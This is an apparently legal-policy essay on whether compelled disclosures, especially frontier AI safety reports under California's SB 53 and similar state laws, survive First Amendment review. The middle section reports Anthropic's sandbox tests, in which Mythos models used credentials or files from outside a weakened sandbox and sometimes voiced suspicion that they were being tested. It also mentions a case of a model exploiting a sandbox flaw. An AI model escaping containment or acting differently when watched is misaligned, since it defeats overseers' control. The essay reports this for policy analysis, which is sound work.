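Listed companies make the most open-ended predictions. Their annual reports generally have to describe the material factors that make an investment in the company risky, where "material" roughly means important to a reasonable investor. The reports must also discuss known trends and uncertainties that are reasonably likely to affect the business. If the bakery chain that had to estimate its suppliers' emissions were listed, it might tell investors that a drought could raise the price of wheat or that a new competitor could take its customers.

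Forecasts are often wrong, and shareholders who lose money may sue. In 1995, Congress created a safe harbor that limits these lawsuits. In a private lawsuit, a company is generally not liable for a forward-looking statement if it labels it as forward-looking and adds meaningful warnings about what could change the results. Even without those warnings, the shareholders must prove that whoever made the statement actually knew it was false. The safe harbor doesn't cover the company's financial statements, its first sale of shares to the public or enforcement by the SEC.

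It also doesn't protect false statements about the present. In 2023, the Ninth Circuit let shareholders pursue a claim that Facebook misled them by saying its users' data could be misused when it knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had already misused some. The Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but dismissed it in 2024 without deciding the question. If the Ninth Circuit was right, a prediction can be partly checked, because it may imply that the event hasn't happened yet.

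### Why securities forecasts stood and California's did not

The bakery chain's warning about drought is a climate forecast, similar to those California wanted. In 2010, the SEC told listed companies that existing rules could require them to discuss climate risks. Both laws could therefore require predictions, so that can't be the difference between them.

This is partly because courts have long treated securities as a special field. In 1978, the Supreme Court cited the exchange of information about securities as an example of communication that the government can regulate without violating the First Amendment. When a company sells shares to the public, the required statements help investors decide whether to buy. California's laws also applied to private companies that had not offered shares to the public. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, that is why the trial judge refused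 to treat the laws as part of the securities system.

The form of the requirement probably mattered too. A listed company that doesn't think climate change is important to its business can usually leave it out of its risk factors, and can describe other risks in its own words. California required every covered company to write about climate, using a framework that included questions about scenarios and strategy. Ordinary risk factors are just as predictive and subjective as climate disclosures, but a warning about a new competitor, for example, isn't ideological.

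Courts can strike down even a securities rule if it requires a moral judgment, as the conflict-minerals case showed. This suggests the political content of California's reports counted against them more than their uncertainty did. But the Ninth Circuit also relied on the reports' weak connection to any particular transaction, and an AI developer that doesn't sell shares to the public could make the same argument about a report on catastrophic risk. A legislature can't assume that the legal grounds for requiring forecasts under securities law extend to every company whose investors want more information.

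### Five devices

These laws rely on five devices, often in combination.

| Device | What it does | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event trigger | Makes a company report something that has happened, whatever the cause | Crashes with automated driving in use | Misses harms that have never happened |
| Evidence threshold | Requires a report or warning before there is proof | Warnings on drug labels | The company still has to weigh the evidence |
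| Confidential recipient | Sends the report to an agency that can't freely publish it | Hazard reports on consumer products | Buyers may not learn of the hazard |
| No-admission clause | Lets a company report while denying fault | Adverse-event reports on drugs | Readers may infer fault anyway |
| Safe harbor | Protects a company from some lawsuits over honest forecasts | Securities filings | Doesn't remove the duty to speak |

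Legislators and agencies seem to have adopted most of these devices for practical reasons. A company that fears a lawsuit will delay its report or have lawyers remove anything useful. But some of the devices also make a free-speech challenge harder. An event trigger helps most, because the company provides a record of what happened rather than an opinion about future harm. A no-admission clause also helps, because it lets the company supply information without endorsing what others might conclude from it.

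A safe harbor is less useful against a free-speech challenge because it reduces a company's liability for errors but doesn't let the company stay silent. SB 253 protected companies from penalties for misstatements about Scope 3 emissions made in good faith and with a reasonable basis, but the Ninth Circuit still held that the duty to report those emissions was probably unconstitutional.

None of these devices works well for a disaster that has no precedent. The kettle company has emails and the carmaker has warranty claims, but a developer whose model might help someone build a weapon may have only test results and argument. An evidence threshold could still apply to the test results. For example, a law could require a report whenever a model passes a specified test, without requiring the developer to estimate how likely a disaster is. Choosing a test that is relevant to the danger would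 involve the same judgment about likelihood, but the legislature or an agency would make it instead of the developer.

### Oregon's drug-price reports

The fullest recent discussion of reports to government is in *PhRMA v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit's decision on Oregon's drug-price law. Manufacturers must report on any drug that costs at least $100 for a month's supply or a shorter course of treatment and whose price rose by 10 percent or more in a year. The report must include the drug's price history, its sales revenue and profit, the costs of making and marketing it, any generic versions, the ten highest prices paid for it in other countries, and "the factors that contributed to the price increase".

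The industry's trade association, PhRMA, directed its free-speech arguments at that last item and won in the trial court. The judge concluded that the reports were commercial speech but too controversial for *Zauderer*, and that the requirement to file them failed intermediate scrutiny because Oregon had no data showing that the reports would reduce prices.

The Ninth Circuit reversed by two votes to one. Judge Koh, writing for the majority, noted that Oregon wanted buyers to know more when they negotiated and had never claimed that its reporting duty would lower prices by itself. The majority found common sense enough to show that publishing price and cost information would help inform buyers. Oregon's case was stronger because the state is itself a major buyer. The court didn't decide whether *Zauderer* applied, since the law passed the stricter test.

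Koh addressed whether a company's reasons are opinions, writing that a manufacturer could disclose the factors it had considered "as a matter of historical fact". Oregon's lawyer had told the court that a list such as "supply cost increases, research costs, and investor return" would be enough. That answer made the duty seem mild, but a buyer would learn almost nothing from such a short list, and the state's regulation had called for a narrative explanation of all major factors. According to the dissent, Oregon amended the regulation during the appeal to make the narrative voluntary, though the statute still requires manufacturers to disclose the factors.

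Judge Bea dissented on the free-speech claim. He did not object to reports of prices, revenue and time on the market, but he thought a company's reasons for its prices went beyond the terms of any sale. Someone buying a Ford pickup, he pointed out, doesn't expect the dealer to reveal Ford's internal tariff forecasts. The majority answered that businesses often explain their prices, as when a restaurant adds a surcharge and blames the cost of eggs. Bea is more persuasive here because the restaurant chooses which reasons to give, but his argument is weaker against a duty that a company can satisfy with a short list.

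PhRMA also challenged Oregon's power to publish its members' trade secrets. The state normally posts the reports, but it withholds trade secrets unless the public interest requires disclosure. PhRMA told the court that manufacturers had claimed more than 10,500 trade secrets by December 2023, and Oregon had never published one. All three judges rejected PhRMA's claim that publishing a trade secret under this exception would always be an unconstitutional taking.

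The Supreme Court hasn't decided whether to hear the case. In its petition, PhRMA (2026) overstates the Ninth Circuit's decision by saying the court held that intermediate scrutiny applies to all reporting requirements about specific products. The court left open the possibility of a more lenient test and described its analysis as tied to the facts. SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O’Day* lists a second question, about property, which is whether companies in "highly regulated" industries can ever reasonably expect to keep their trade secrets. A ruling for Oregon on that question might not hurt AI developers much, since their industry has been far less regulated than the drug industry.

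### Does it matter that only an agency reads the report?

In *Stolfi*, the two sides disagreed about when courts should apply strict scrutiny to laws requiring reports to government. PhRMA wanted courts to treat every such report like a message to the public and apply strict scrutiny unless the report was commercial speech. Oregon wanted strict scrutiny only for reports that make a company express a political or ideological view. The majority called Oregon's approach sounder but didn't adopt it, because the drug-price law would survive under either, so its discussion may persuade later judges but doesn't bind them.

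Several earlier decisions support Oregon. In *United States v. Sindel* (1995), the Eighth Circuit rejected a compelled-speech challenge to a tax form on which people who receive large cash payments must name the payer. It reasoned that the form required people to give the government information, not to spread a message. The D.C. Circuit's lenient 2011 decision on reports to the SEC, *Full Value Advisors v. SEC*, also supports Oregon, but the court didn't rule on the part of the regulation that made investment managers' holdings public, because that dispute wasn't ready for decision.

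*Riley* also helps Oregon, because the Supreme Court suggested that North Carolina could publish the financial forms its fundraisers already had to file. Koh reasonably inferred that the Court saw no serious problem with the forms, although nobody in *Riley* had challenged them.

The strongest authority on the other side is *NetChoice v. Bonta*, where the same court applied strict scrutiny to required confidential assessments of harm to children. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, it applied strict scrutiny to required reports that the state would publish. Koh attributed both decisions to the political opinions that the laws required. Bea replied that the court in *X Corp.* had first asked whether the reports were commercial speech, as it would for any other compelled speech, and that the majority had no authority to replace that question with a new one. The Supreme Court's 2021 decision on charities'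 donors also shows that disclosure to the government alone can be a serious burden, but that case concerned freedom of association.

Oregon's approach has an important practical advantage over PhRMA's, under which a report would need to count as commercial speech to avoid strict scrutiny. A report to an agency looks less commercial than an advertisement. Koh thought it would be odd if a state could more easily make a drug company announce a price increase in every television advertisement than in one yearly report. PhRMA's approach might also subject charities' public tax forms, which describe their work and finances, to strict scrutiny merely because charities aren't selling anything.

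xAI would go further than PhRMA. In xAI's *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), it argues that intermediate scrutiny was designed for restrictions on commercial speech and has no role when a company isn't speaking at all. The brief warns that states could otherwise make Hermès explain how it chooses who may buy a Birkin bag. The argument has some force for facts that merely interest shoppers. But the kettle company wasn't speaking about its handles either. If silence were enough to trigger strict scrutiny, the government might have to defend each hazard-reporting rule under a test that laws rarely survive. xAI allows that health and safety warnings may get more lenient review because of their long history, but a confidential report to an agency isn't a warning to anyone.

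The better view is that a legislature can more easily require a company to report facts about a product and its hazards when the report goes only to an agency, but that it still can't demand a political opinion. The company isn't telling its customers anything it disagrees with, and it can explain the evidence to officials who know the subject. But this protection depends on the report staying confidential. A report can become public under public-records laws even if the reporting statute doesn't require anyone to publish it, so a legislature that wants the benefit of confidentiality should include an exemption from those laws.

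A legislature also has to choose a recipient that suits the disclosure law's purpose. Oregon could defend its reports as a way to inform buyers because it posts most of what it receives. A state that keeps a report secret can't use that defense, so it would have to show that officials need the information for another purpose, such as investigating a hazard or ordering a recall. A court may then ask whether the agency has the power and the staff to do so.

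## Which duties in frontier AI safety laws are factual, and which call for judgment?

California's SB 53 requires developers to disclose both facts and judgments, so a court could uphold some of its duties and strike down others. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the act in a database of AI laws, includes a clause that keeps the rest of the act in force if a court invalidates one part. New York's RAISE Act has a similar clause.

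SB 53's basic duties apply to every frontier developer, meaning anyone who has trained or started to train a model above the computing threshold. Its heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which apply only to large developers and can be up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for repeat violations.

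No court appears to have ruled on any of these duties, so the last column of the table is a prediction.

| Duty | Content | Recipient | Closest precedent | Likely test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The developer's own procedures, including thresholds it has to choose | Public | Platforms' current policies (allowed); reports on moderating hate speech and disinformation (blocked) | Intermediate or strict |
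| Basic deployment report | Records | Public | Labels of origin on meat; AB 2013 | *Zauderer* or intermediate |
| Summary of catastrophic-risk assessments | Measurements, forecasts and judgments | Public | California's climate-risk reports (probably unconstitutional) | Strict in the Ninth Circuit, less certain elsewhere |
| Incident report | Mostly events, with some judgment | State agency | Hazard reports on consumer products (rarely challenged) | Probably no stricter than intermediate |
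| Summary of internal-use assessments | Forecasts and judgments | State agency, in confidence | Oregon's drug-price reports (upheld); assessments of harm to children (blocked) | Unsettled |
| Ban on misleading statements | None required | Anyone the developer addresses | Laws on false advertising | No protection for misleading commercial speech; a stricter test for other speech |
| Audit report (Illinois only) | An outsider's judgment | Public and state officials, with redactions | Messages in a utility's billing envelopes (struck down) | Intermediate or strict |

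### The safety framework

SB 53 lists ten subjects that a safety framework must cover. They include how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what it does when a model reaches a threshold, how it protects model weights from theft and how it uses outside testers. The developer must also follow the framework, but that duty regulates conduct, so most of the free-speech dispute would be about the duty to write and publish it.

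A developer that already has a framework can publish an existing record, but one that doesn't must first form some opinions. Suppose the company whose chatbot scored 62 out of 100 on the virus questions must choose the score at which it would add safeguards. If it publishes a threshold of 70, it tells the public that it considers 62 tolerable without added safeguards.

The developer still has a lot of freedom, because the statute sets no threshold and only requires it to describe how it "approaches" each subject. A developer that considered catastrophe very unlikely could say so and set its thresholds high. It is less clear whether it could say that it has no thresholds because it sees no need for them. California made a similar argument about hate-speech policies in *X Corp. v. Bonta* and lost. But people disagree about what hate speech is. Everyone agrees that the deaths of fifty people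 would be a harm, and the dispute about AI is mostly over how likely such harm is.

California and New York require nearly identical frameworks and deployment reports, though Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes them as identical. The New York State Senate's text requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, which would give a regulator better grounds than California's wording for rejecting a two-page framework. Illinois uses California's wording, but its framework duty does not start until January 1, 2028.

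All three laws also require a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version within 30 days, with a justification. The new text is a record, but the justification states the developer's reasons, and courts disagree about whether statements of reasons are fact or opinion. A legislature could avoid this dispute by requiring only a copy with the changes marked. Readers could then see whether the developer had weakened a safeguard, though they might not learn why.

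### The deployment report

When a frontier developer releases a new model, it must publish the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any general restrictions on use, and a way to contact the company. This is the easiest public duty to defend because the information describes the product on offer and the developer already knows all of it.

Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and other steps they took under their framework. The extent of outside evaluators' involvement is a factual matter. The assessments are harder to classify because they usually combine test scores with a conclusion about danger.

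California could argue that a summary of an assessment only reports what the company concluded, which is a historical fact. The Ninth Circuit accepted a similar argument about drug companies' reasons for raising prices. But SB 53 also requires the company to have a framework that covers such assessments, and to follow it, so the state makes the company form an opinion and then publish it. California's argument is stronger when applied to a developer that assessed these risks before the law existed than to one that started only because of the law.

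*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as published by Public.Law, lets developers include all this in a system card, the technical report that many already publish with a new model. The Illinois General Assembly added that the risk summaries must be machine-readable "to facilitate verification of model claims". That would help someone compare test scores across companies, but it would not make a developer's opinions easier to verify.

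### A percentage and a rating

A recent system card shows how a test result differs from a risk rating. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are the same underlying model. Fable has stronger safeguards and is open to everyone, while organizations have to apply for Mythos.

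Anthropic tested whether Claude Mythos 5.2 would break out of a sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate a program from the rest of a computer system. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the company ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and that most could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of the scenarios, compared with 21 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 39 percent for Mythos 5.

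The 3.1 percent figure is a measurement. Anthropic also rated the risk of unsafe behavior in high-stakes situations as "low", which is a judgment because rerunning the test could not show whether 3.1 percent is low.

The percentage is also hard to interpret. It may overstate how often the model would escape in ordinary use, since Anthropic had weakened the sandbox and made escape the only solution to most of the tasks. It could also understate that rate, because the model voiced suspicions of a test more often than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes real-world behavior harder to predict.

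Nobody could have worked out the rating from the percentage alone. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected its system card for Mythos 5 to describe the alignment risk, roughly the danger that a model will act against its developer's intentions, as "very low" rather than "low". The newer model therefore has a worse rating, even though it left the sandbox less than a tenth as often. The rating and the test result may still be consistent. The 39 percent figure comes from the November comparison, and Anthropic may not have had it in June. A more capable model can also do more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves.

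In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi calls Anthropic's borderline risk decisions "a function of vibes", meaning that the company gathers a lot of data and then relies on its impression of the data. The blogger tentatively agrees with Anthropic that the alignment risk is low, but strongly disputes its decision on whether AI is speeding up its own research enough to cross a threshold in its safety policy.

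In the system card, Anthropic said it believed that using Mythos 5.2 internally did not double its rate of progress. thezvi cites an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by a factor of 1.88, with a plausible range of 1.62 to 2.28. That estimate concerned a different internal model of similar ability, but it makes the company's confidence look doubtful. The day after the release, Anthropic updated its filing for a public share sale to say that it had met the threshold, because the policy applies when the company will "observe or expect" a certain acceleration, and it expected one from future models.

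Both statements could be honest, since one was about the current model and the other was about future models. The example shows that even a yes-or-no answer about a threshold can contain a forecast.

### Incident reports

Most of the incidents developers must report under SB 53 involve harm that has already happened. For example, a developer must report a death or injury that results when someone steals a model's weights or when the developer loses control of a model. As with car crash reporting, a specific event triggers the duty, so fairly little depends on the company's opinion.

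Reporting one kind of incident requires much more judgment. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls if this happens outside a test designed to produce such behavior and "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", even if nobody has been hurt.

The sandbox results for Mythos 5.2 would presumably not count, because Anthropic designed the test to see whether the model would escape. An incident with the previous version is less clear. During external testing, a partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity and disclosed it anyway. The file access is a fact, but to decide whether the law required a report, the company would have to ask whether the model had used deception, what the test was for, and whether the episode showed a material increase in catastrophic risk.

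A California developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, starting when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. The Consumer Product Safety Commission uses the same kind of evidence threshold. In all three states, a developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

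The incident report has to explain why the incident meets the legal definition, which could make a company feel that it is confessing. New York's law partly addresses this by stating that a large developer can still argue that another person or factor may be responsible for the harm. SB 53 has no comparable clause, but California could easily add one. California could also let a developer report the events and say that it doesn't think they qualify, as a kettle manufacturer can when it reports a loose handle.

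All three states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. The public will see only anonymized totals in yearly reports, which start in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. A customer may therefore never find out which company's model was involved in an incident.

### Confidential reports on internal use

A company may use a powerful model in its own research for months before releasing it, or may never release it. SB 53 therefore requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries contain at least as much forecasting and judgment as the public ones, but a court might treat this requirement more leniently because the summaries go to the state rather than the public.

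California can point to the Ninth Circuit's discussion of reports to government in the Oregon case, which favored strict scrutiny only for reports that express political or ideological views. A developer would answer with *NetChoice v. Bonta*, where the same court blocked a requirement to prepare confidential assessments of harm to children. The state has the better argument, because the assessments in *NetChoice* concerned the risk that children would see harmful speech, while the frontier AI assessments concern weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape control. The court also left room for some required risk reports.

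California lets the developer replace the three-month schedule with another reasonable one, while New York and Illinois require the agency to agree to the change. New York's text also appears to contain a drafting mistake. It exempts internal-use reports from the public-records law if they are made under section 1421, but the duty to send them is in section 1422. A court would probably read the exemption to cover these reports, because section 1422 itself provides for confidential submission. But New York should correct the reference, because much of the free-speech argument depends on confidentiality.

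### Misleading statements

SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also forbids large developers to mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. These bans don't require anyone to publish anything, but they also apply outside the documents the law requires, so they could cover an advertisement or an interview.

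States can easily punish misleading advertisements, but an executive's essay on whether AI threatens humanity may not be commercial speech. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a federal law against lying about receiving military medals, so a state generally can't punish a statement just because it is false.

The ban also makes the required risk summaries more burdensome. It exempts a statement only if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. In private lawsuits, by contrast, the safe harbor for securities forecasts protects an honest forecast even if it was unreasonable. Under SB 53, a developer that honestly puts a risk at one in a million could face a penalty if the attorney general persuades a court that the estimate was unreasonable. The state would then be deciding what a reasonable person may believe about a disputed danger. For forecasts,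 California could penalize only those the developer didn't believe, and keep the stricter rule for test results and other facts.

### Illinois's audits

From 2028, large developers in Illinois must pay an independent auditor each year to check whether they comply with the act's rules on frameworks, deployment reports and related duties. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor reports on whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer must post a summary and a redacted copy of the report on its website within 30 days of receiving it.

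The auditor mainly checks whether the company followed its own written procedures, so the auditor doesn't have to say how dangerous a model is. If the framework requires a test for cyberattack skills before every release, whether the company ran that test is a checkable fact. Deciding whether a deviation was "material" or whether the internal controls are good enough takes judgment.

The developer may have to publish an auditor's criticism of it on its own website. It could compare itself to the utility that had to include a ratepayers' group's messages in its billing envelopes. The comparison isn't perfect, because the developer chooses the auditor and the report is about its compliance with safety rules rather than a political dispute. The developer can also post a reply. Illinois could remove most of the problem by having a state agency publish the redacted report, which the developer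 already has to send to the state.

### Would a list of facts be enough?

Matt Perault works on AI policy at a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies and so has a financial interest in lighter duties for them. He opposes making developers report on uncertain risks. His proposed alternative, "AI Model Facts," would have them disclose basic facts about a model. Its name resembles that of the Nutrition Facts panel on food.

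The case against risk duties is the same whoever makes it. A company that has to discuss how its product might cause a massacre will seem to accept that the question is serious, even if it answers that the chance is negligible. Readers can't check that answer. If the company knows a regulator may later call its answer unreasonable, it also has good reason to let lawyers write it, and then the public will learn very little.

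The basic part of SB 53's deployment report is already close to a list of model facts. A law that required only those facts would be much easier to defend, but people would learn almost nothing about danger from it. Two chatbots could have the same release date, languages and intended uses even if one answered 5 of the 100 virus questions correctly and the other answered 62. Nutrition labels work because the numbers on them, such as grams of salt, have a known connection to health, while a model's release date has no such connection to safety.

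Supporters of risk duties also have a good reply to the speech objection. SB 53 requires a developer to describe its practices for its own product in its own words, without supplying a warning or dictating its conclusions. The developer may say that it thinks the risks are overstated. The Ninth Circuit upheld Berkeley's notice requirement for phone retailers, who had less freedom because the city wrote the notice.

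Some developers want a version of these duties. Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* would require companies to publish a framework and summarize their testing procedures, their results and the safeguards the framework requires. Anthropic has an interest in this, because it already publishes such documents and the cost would fall more heavily on rivals that don't. Anthropic also can't waive another company's right to object. But the proposal suggests that a developer can comply without publishing anything that would ruin its business.

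I think duties to disclose risks are more useful to the public than a bare list of facts, but most of their value comes from the tests and decisions behind the company's conclusion. A legislature can more easily require companies to disclose those than the conclusion itself.

### How far does *Sanchez* reach?

Under *Sanchez*, the most vulnerable part of SB 53 is the public summary of catastrophic-risk assessments, because the Ninth Circuit objected in that case to speculative and contested assessments in California's climate-risk law, SB 261. The duties to choose thresholds and justify changes to a framework are also at some risk. The basic deployment report is much safer because it resembles the emissions figures that the court allowed.

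SB 53 differs from SB 261 in ways that help California defend it. Companies covered by SB 261 had to predict outside events such as droughts and new legislation, using a framework the state had chosen, while AI developers under SB 53 assess a product they built and can test, using a method they largely choose themselves. SB 261 also covered thousands of companies in every industry, many with little to do with climate policy, while SB 53 requires risk summaries only from the few companies that make the most powerful models.

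But SB 53's disclosures may be less closely linked to a transaction than SB 261's reports, which at least told investors and lenders how a company might lose money. SB 53 is mainly meant to protect people who may never use the product. Someone who wants a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet has little commercial reason to ask whether it could help a stranger make a weapon. The state would have a stronger argument with the sandbox test, because a business that runs a model on its own computers has an obvious reason to care whether the model will take credentials it wasn't given.

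If a court applied strict scrutiny, California could easily show that preventing mass deaths is a compelling interest. It would have more trouble showing that it needs public reports, because a developer could point out that SB 53 already sends some risk assessments to the state in confidence. The finding that major developers published frameworks voluntarily suggests that the burden is small, but it also lets a challenger argue that the state could rely on encouragement, which was one of the alternatives the court mentioned for SB 261. California's best answer is that outside researchers can find mistakes that a small state office would miss.

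*Sanchez* binds federal trial courts only in the Ninth Circuit. New York is in the Second Circuit, which has read *Zauderer* more broadly, and Illinois is in the Seventh. It could therefore be unconstitutional for California to require a risk summary that New York may lawfully require, and a developer that sold its models nationwide would still have to publish it.

### Lawsuits and federal preemption

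As of early December 2026, no court appears to have blocked any of the three laws, and no one appears to have challenged them directly. The nearest threat is xAI's appeal over training data. Ben Rashkovich of Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, which supports California in that case, told Transformer in July that repeated requests for injunctions could leave such laws "pausing or possibly unpausing unpredictably" while models became more dangerous.

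Nobody has sued, perhaps partly because the RAISE Act and the main Illinois duties haven't taken effect yet. SB 53 is in force, but the companies with the most to report were publishing similar documents before it passed.

Federal law could also displace, or preempt, the state laws. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* describes a White House executive order meant to limit state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding. An executive order can direct the government's lawyers and some of its money, but it can't override a state statute. That would take an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling. Congress doesn't appear to have passed a law displacing the three acts. In July, Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) called them "essentially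 a national framework", even without federal action.

California and New York may let a developer satisfy their incident-reporting duties by following a federal standard that is at least substantially equivalent. Illinois would let a developer satisfy its whole act this way, but only if the federal rules also required independent audits. A federal rule that covered only incident reports could therefore replace part of California's SB 53 but no part of Illinois's act.

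If Congress preempted the state laws and imposed a national duty to assess catastrophic risk, developers could bring the same First Amendment challenge against the federal law.

### Rewriting a duty to judge as a duty to publish

Sokhansanj and Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organization, advise legislators to start with the problem they want to solve and the information they need to solve it. They recommend asking for facts, tying disclosures to the product and avoiding the government's framing of contested issues. This advice would favor a duty to name training-data sources over a duty to assess possible bias. They also warn that a court ruling against a badly designed law may become a precedent that makes better laws harder to defend.

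SB 53's duty to summarize catastrophic-risk assessments could follow this advice if the legislature replaced it with something like this:

> (a) Before or when it deploys a new frontier model, a large frontier developer shall publish the following for each test it ran under its safety framework: (1) the method, including the number of attempts, the tools available to the model and the safeguards in use; (2) the result; (3) any threshold the developer had set for the result, and the date it did so; and (4) what the developer decided to do about the model after seeing the result. (b) If the developer had set no threshold, it shall say so. (c) The developer may make the redactions this act already allows. (d) This section does not require the developer to state how likely or how acceptable any harm is. Publication is not an admission that a model is dangerous, and the developer may add any explanation.

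For the sandbox test, Anthropic would report the weakened sandbox, the roughly 1,800 scenarios and the 3.1 percent result. It would also report any threshold it had set for the test and its decision to release the model. It could still call the risk "low", but the law wouldn't require a rating.

Requiring a company to publish its threshold with a date would be especially useful, because the company couldn't then quietly raise the threshold after seeing a model's score. In a biology test described in the Mythos 5.2 system card, graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the participants' work without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. Anthropic decided that the model hadn't reached its next biology threshold. thezvi agreed, but complained that nobody outside the company knew what higher number would have changed the decision.

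If a court accepted that the tests were relevant to customers, the new duty would probably face intermediate scrutiny at worst. It would still involve some judgment, because the graders' 15 days is an expert estimate rather than a count, and a threshold based on what a company expects would reveal a forecast. But the company would be reporting what it had measured and done, and the state wouldn't be asking it to judge the chance of disaster.

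California's SB 53 succeeded SB 1047, a broader bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the narrower law dropped requirements to disclose testing. The remaining duty to summarize risk assessments is harder to defend under the First Amendment than those requirements, though legislators may have seen dropping them as a concession to developers.

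Under the rewrite, the public would no longer be entitled to the developer's overall conclusion, which draws on far more knowledge than an outsider could get from a list of scores. A reader who saw 3.1 percent for the sandbox and 15 days for biology would have no obvious way to combine them. The report would also omit dangers that no test covers, which may matter most for a new kind of model.

Developers could also respond by testing less, since they would only have to publish the tests they ran. A legislature could require certain tests, but officials would then have to decide which dangers mattered and keep the list of tests up to date. Publishing detailed methods could help people who want to misuse a model, or help developers train models to do well on the published tests, so some of the most informative results would be redacted.

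A company that has to call a risk "low" also makes a claim that employees and rivals can later cite against it. To keep some of that accountability, a state could require companies to publish their tests, results, thresholds and decisions, and to give their overall judgment in a confidential report to an agency with the staff to question it. Officials would see the company's reasoning, but the public would have to trust them to act on it.

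## Do courts outside the United States draw the same line?

Canada and the European Union both protect what companies say. Their judges first ask whether the law limits a right, often agree fairly quickly that it does, and then decide whether the limit is proportionate to its purpose. They don't begin by asking whether a required disclosure is commercial, factual or uncontroversial, so they don't automatically treat a required fact leniently or a required forecast with suspicion.

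### The Canadian test

The Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms guarantees freedom of expression, subject to "reasonable limits" that the government can justify in a free and democratic society. The test for such limits comes from a 1986 case, *R. v. Oakes*, and the Supreme Court of Canada's *Canada (Attorney General) v. JTI-Macdonald Corp* (2007) gives a full account of it. The government must first show that the law has a "pressing and substantial" aim. It must then pass three further steps:

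1. The law has a rational connection to the aim. Logic can be enough where nobody can measure the effect scientifically.
2. The law impairs the right as little as reasonably possible. On a complex social problem, it is enough to have chosen one of several reasonable alternatives.
3. The benefits of the law justify the harm to the right.

Suppose Canada required the imaginary chatbot's sign-up page to display its score of 62 on the virus questions. A court would ask whether the score helps customers understand a danger, whether a milder notice would work as well, and whether the benefit outweighs the intrusion on the company's message. It wouldn't have to decide whether the score was "purely factual", though a misleading score would be hard to justify on the first question.

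Canadian courts, like American ones, treat an order to state facts as a limit on expression. In a 1989 case, a labor arbitrator had ordered an employer to give an unjustly dismissed worker a letter of recommendation containing only uncontested facts. The court found that the order limited the employer's freedom of expression, which includes "the right to say nothing", but a majority held that the limit was justified.

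### Why attribution mattered for tobacco warnings

In 1988 Canada's Parliament banned almost all tobacco advertising and required health warnings on packs. The warnings were unattributed, and the companies couldn't reply to them because, apart from information that legislation required, they could print little more than names and trademarks. In *RJR MacDonald Inc. v. Canada Attorney General* (1995), five of the Supreme Court of Canada's nine judges struck down both the ban and the warning requirement.

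The majority did not object to health warnings themselves, and Justice McLachlin wrote that the government was clearly justified in requiring them. But the companies said that some smokers would take an anonymous warning for the manufacturer's own opinion, and they pointed to American warnings, which named the Surgeon General. The government had to show why the warnings had to be anonymous and the rest of the pack nearly empty. The majority accepted the trial judge's finding that the government had produced no evidence that a warning with a named author would be less effective.

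Justice La Forest, dissenting, thought everyone already knew that the government was behind the warnings, and that a bare "SMOKING CAN KILL YOU" would be more striking. He cited an expert report that adolescents treat public disagreement between experts as permission to do as they like, so they might see a warning signed by a health department as one side of an argument. That is plausible, but the government had the burden of proof and could have tested signed and unsigned warnings on teenagers.

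Canada's Parliament passed a new tobacco law in 1997. It allowed some advertising, and regulations under it enlarged the warnings from 33 to 50 percent of the main surfaces of the pack. The companies could now attribute the warnings to Health Canada, the federal health department. In 2007 all nine judges of the Supreme Court upheld the larger warnings.

The Canadian government argued that the new cigarette warnings didn't limit expression, since they carried its own name and left half the pack free. The Supreme Court of Canada held that they did limit expression, but that the limit was justified. There was evidence that bigger warnings might have more effect, and the manufacturers had treated the increase as a threat and devised ways to counter it. The court added that Parliament doesn't have to choose a less effective alternative. By contrast, an American appeals court blocked San Francisco's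 warning on sugary drinks partly because it took up 20 percent of an advertisement.

Attribution helped the Canadian government more than it helped California with glyphosate and acrylamide, probably because the science was more settled. By 2007 the danger of smoking was beyond serious dispute, and half of smokers were expected to die of it, so the main remaining objection was that the companies had to deliver the message. Naming Health Canada as the source answers most of that objection, but neither tobacco case shows how a Canadian court would treat a warning that scientists disagreed about.

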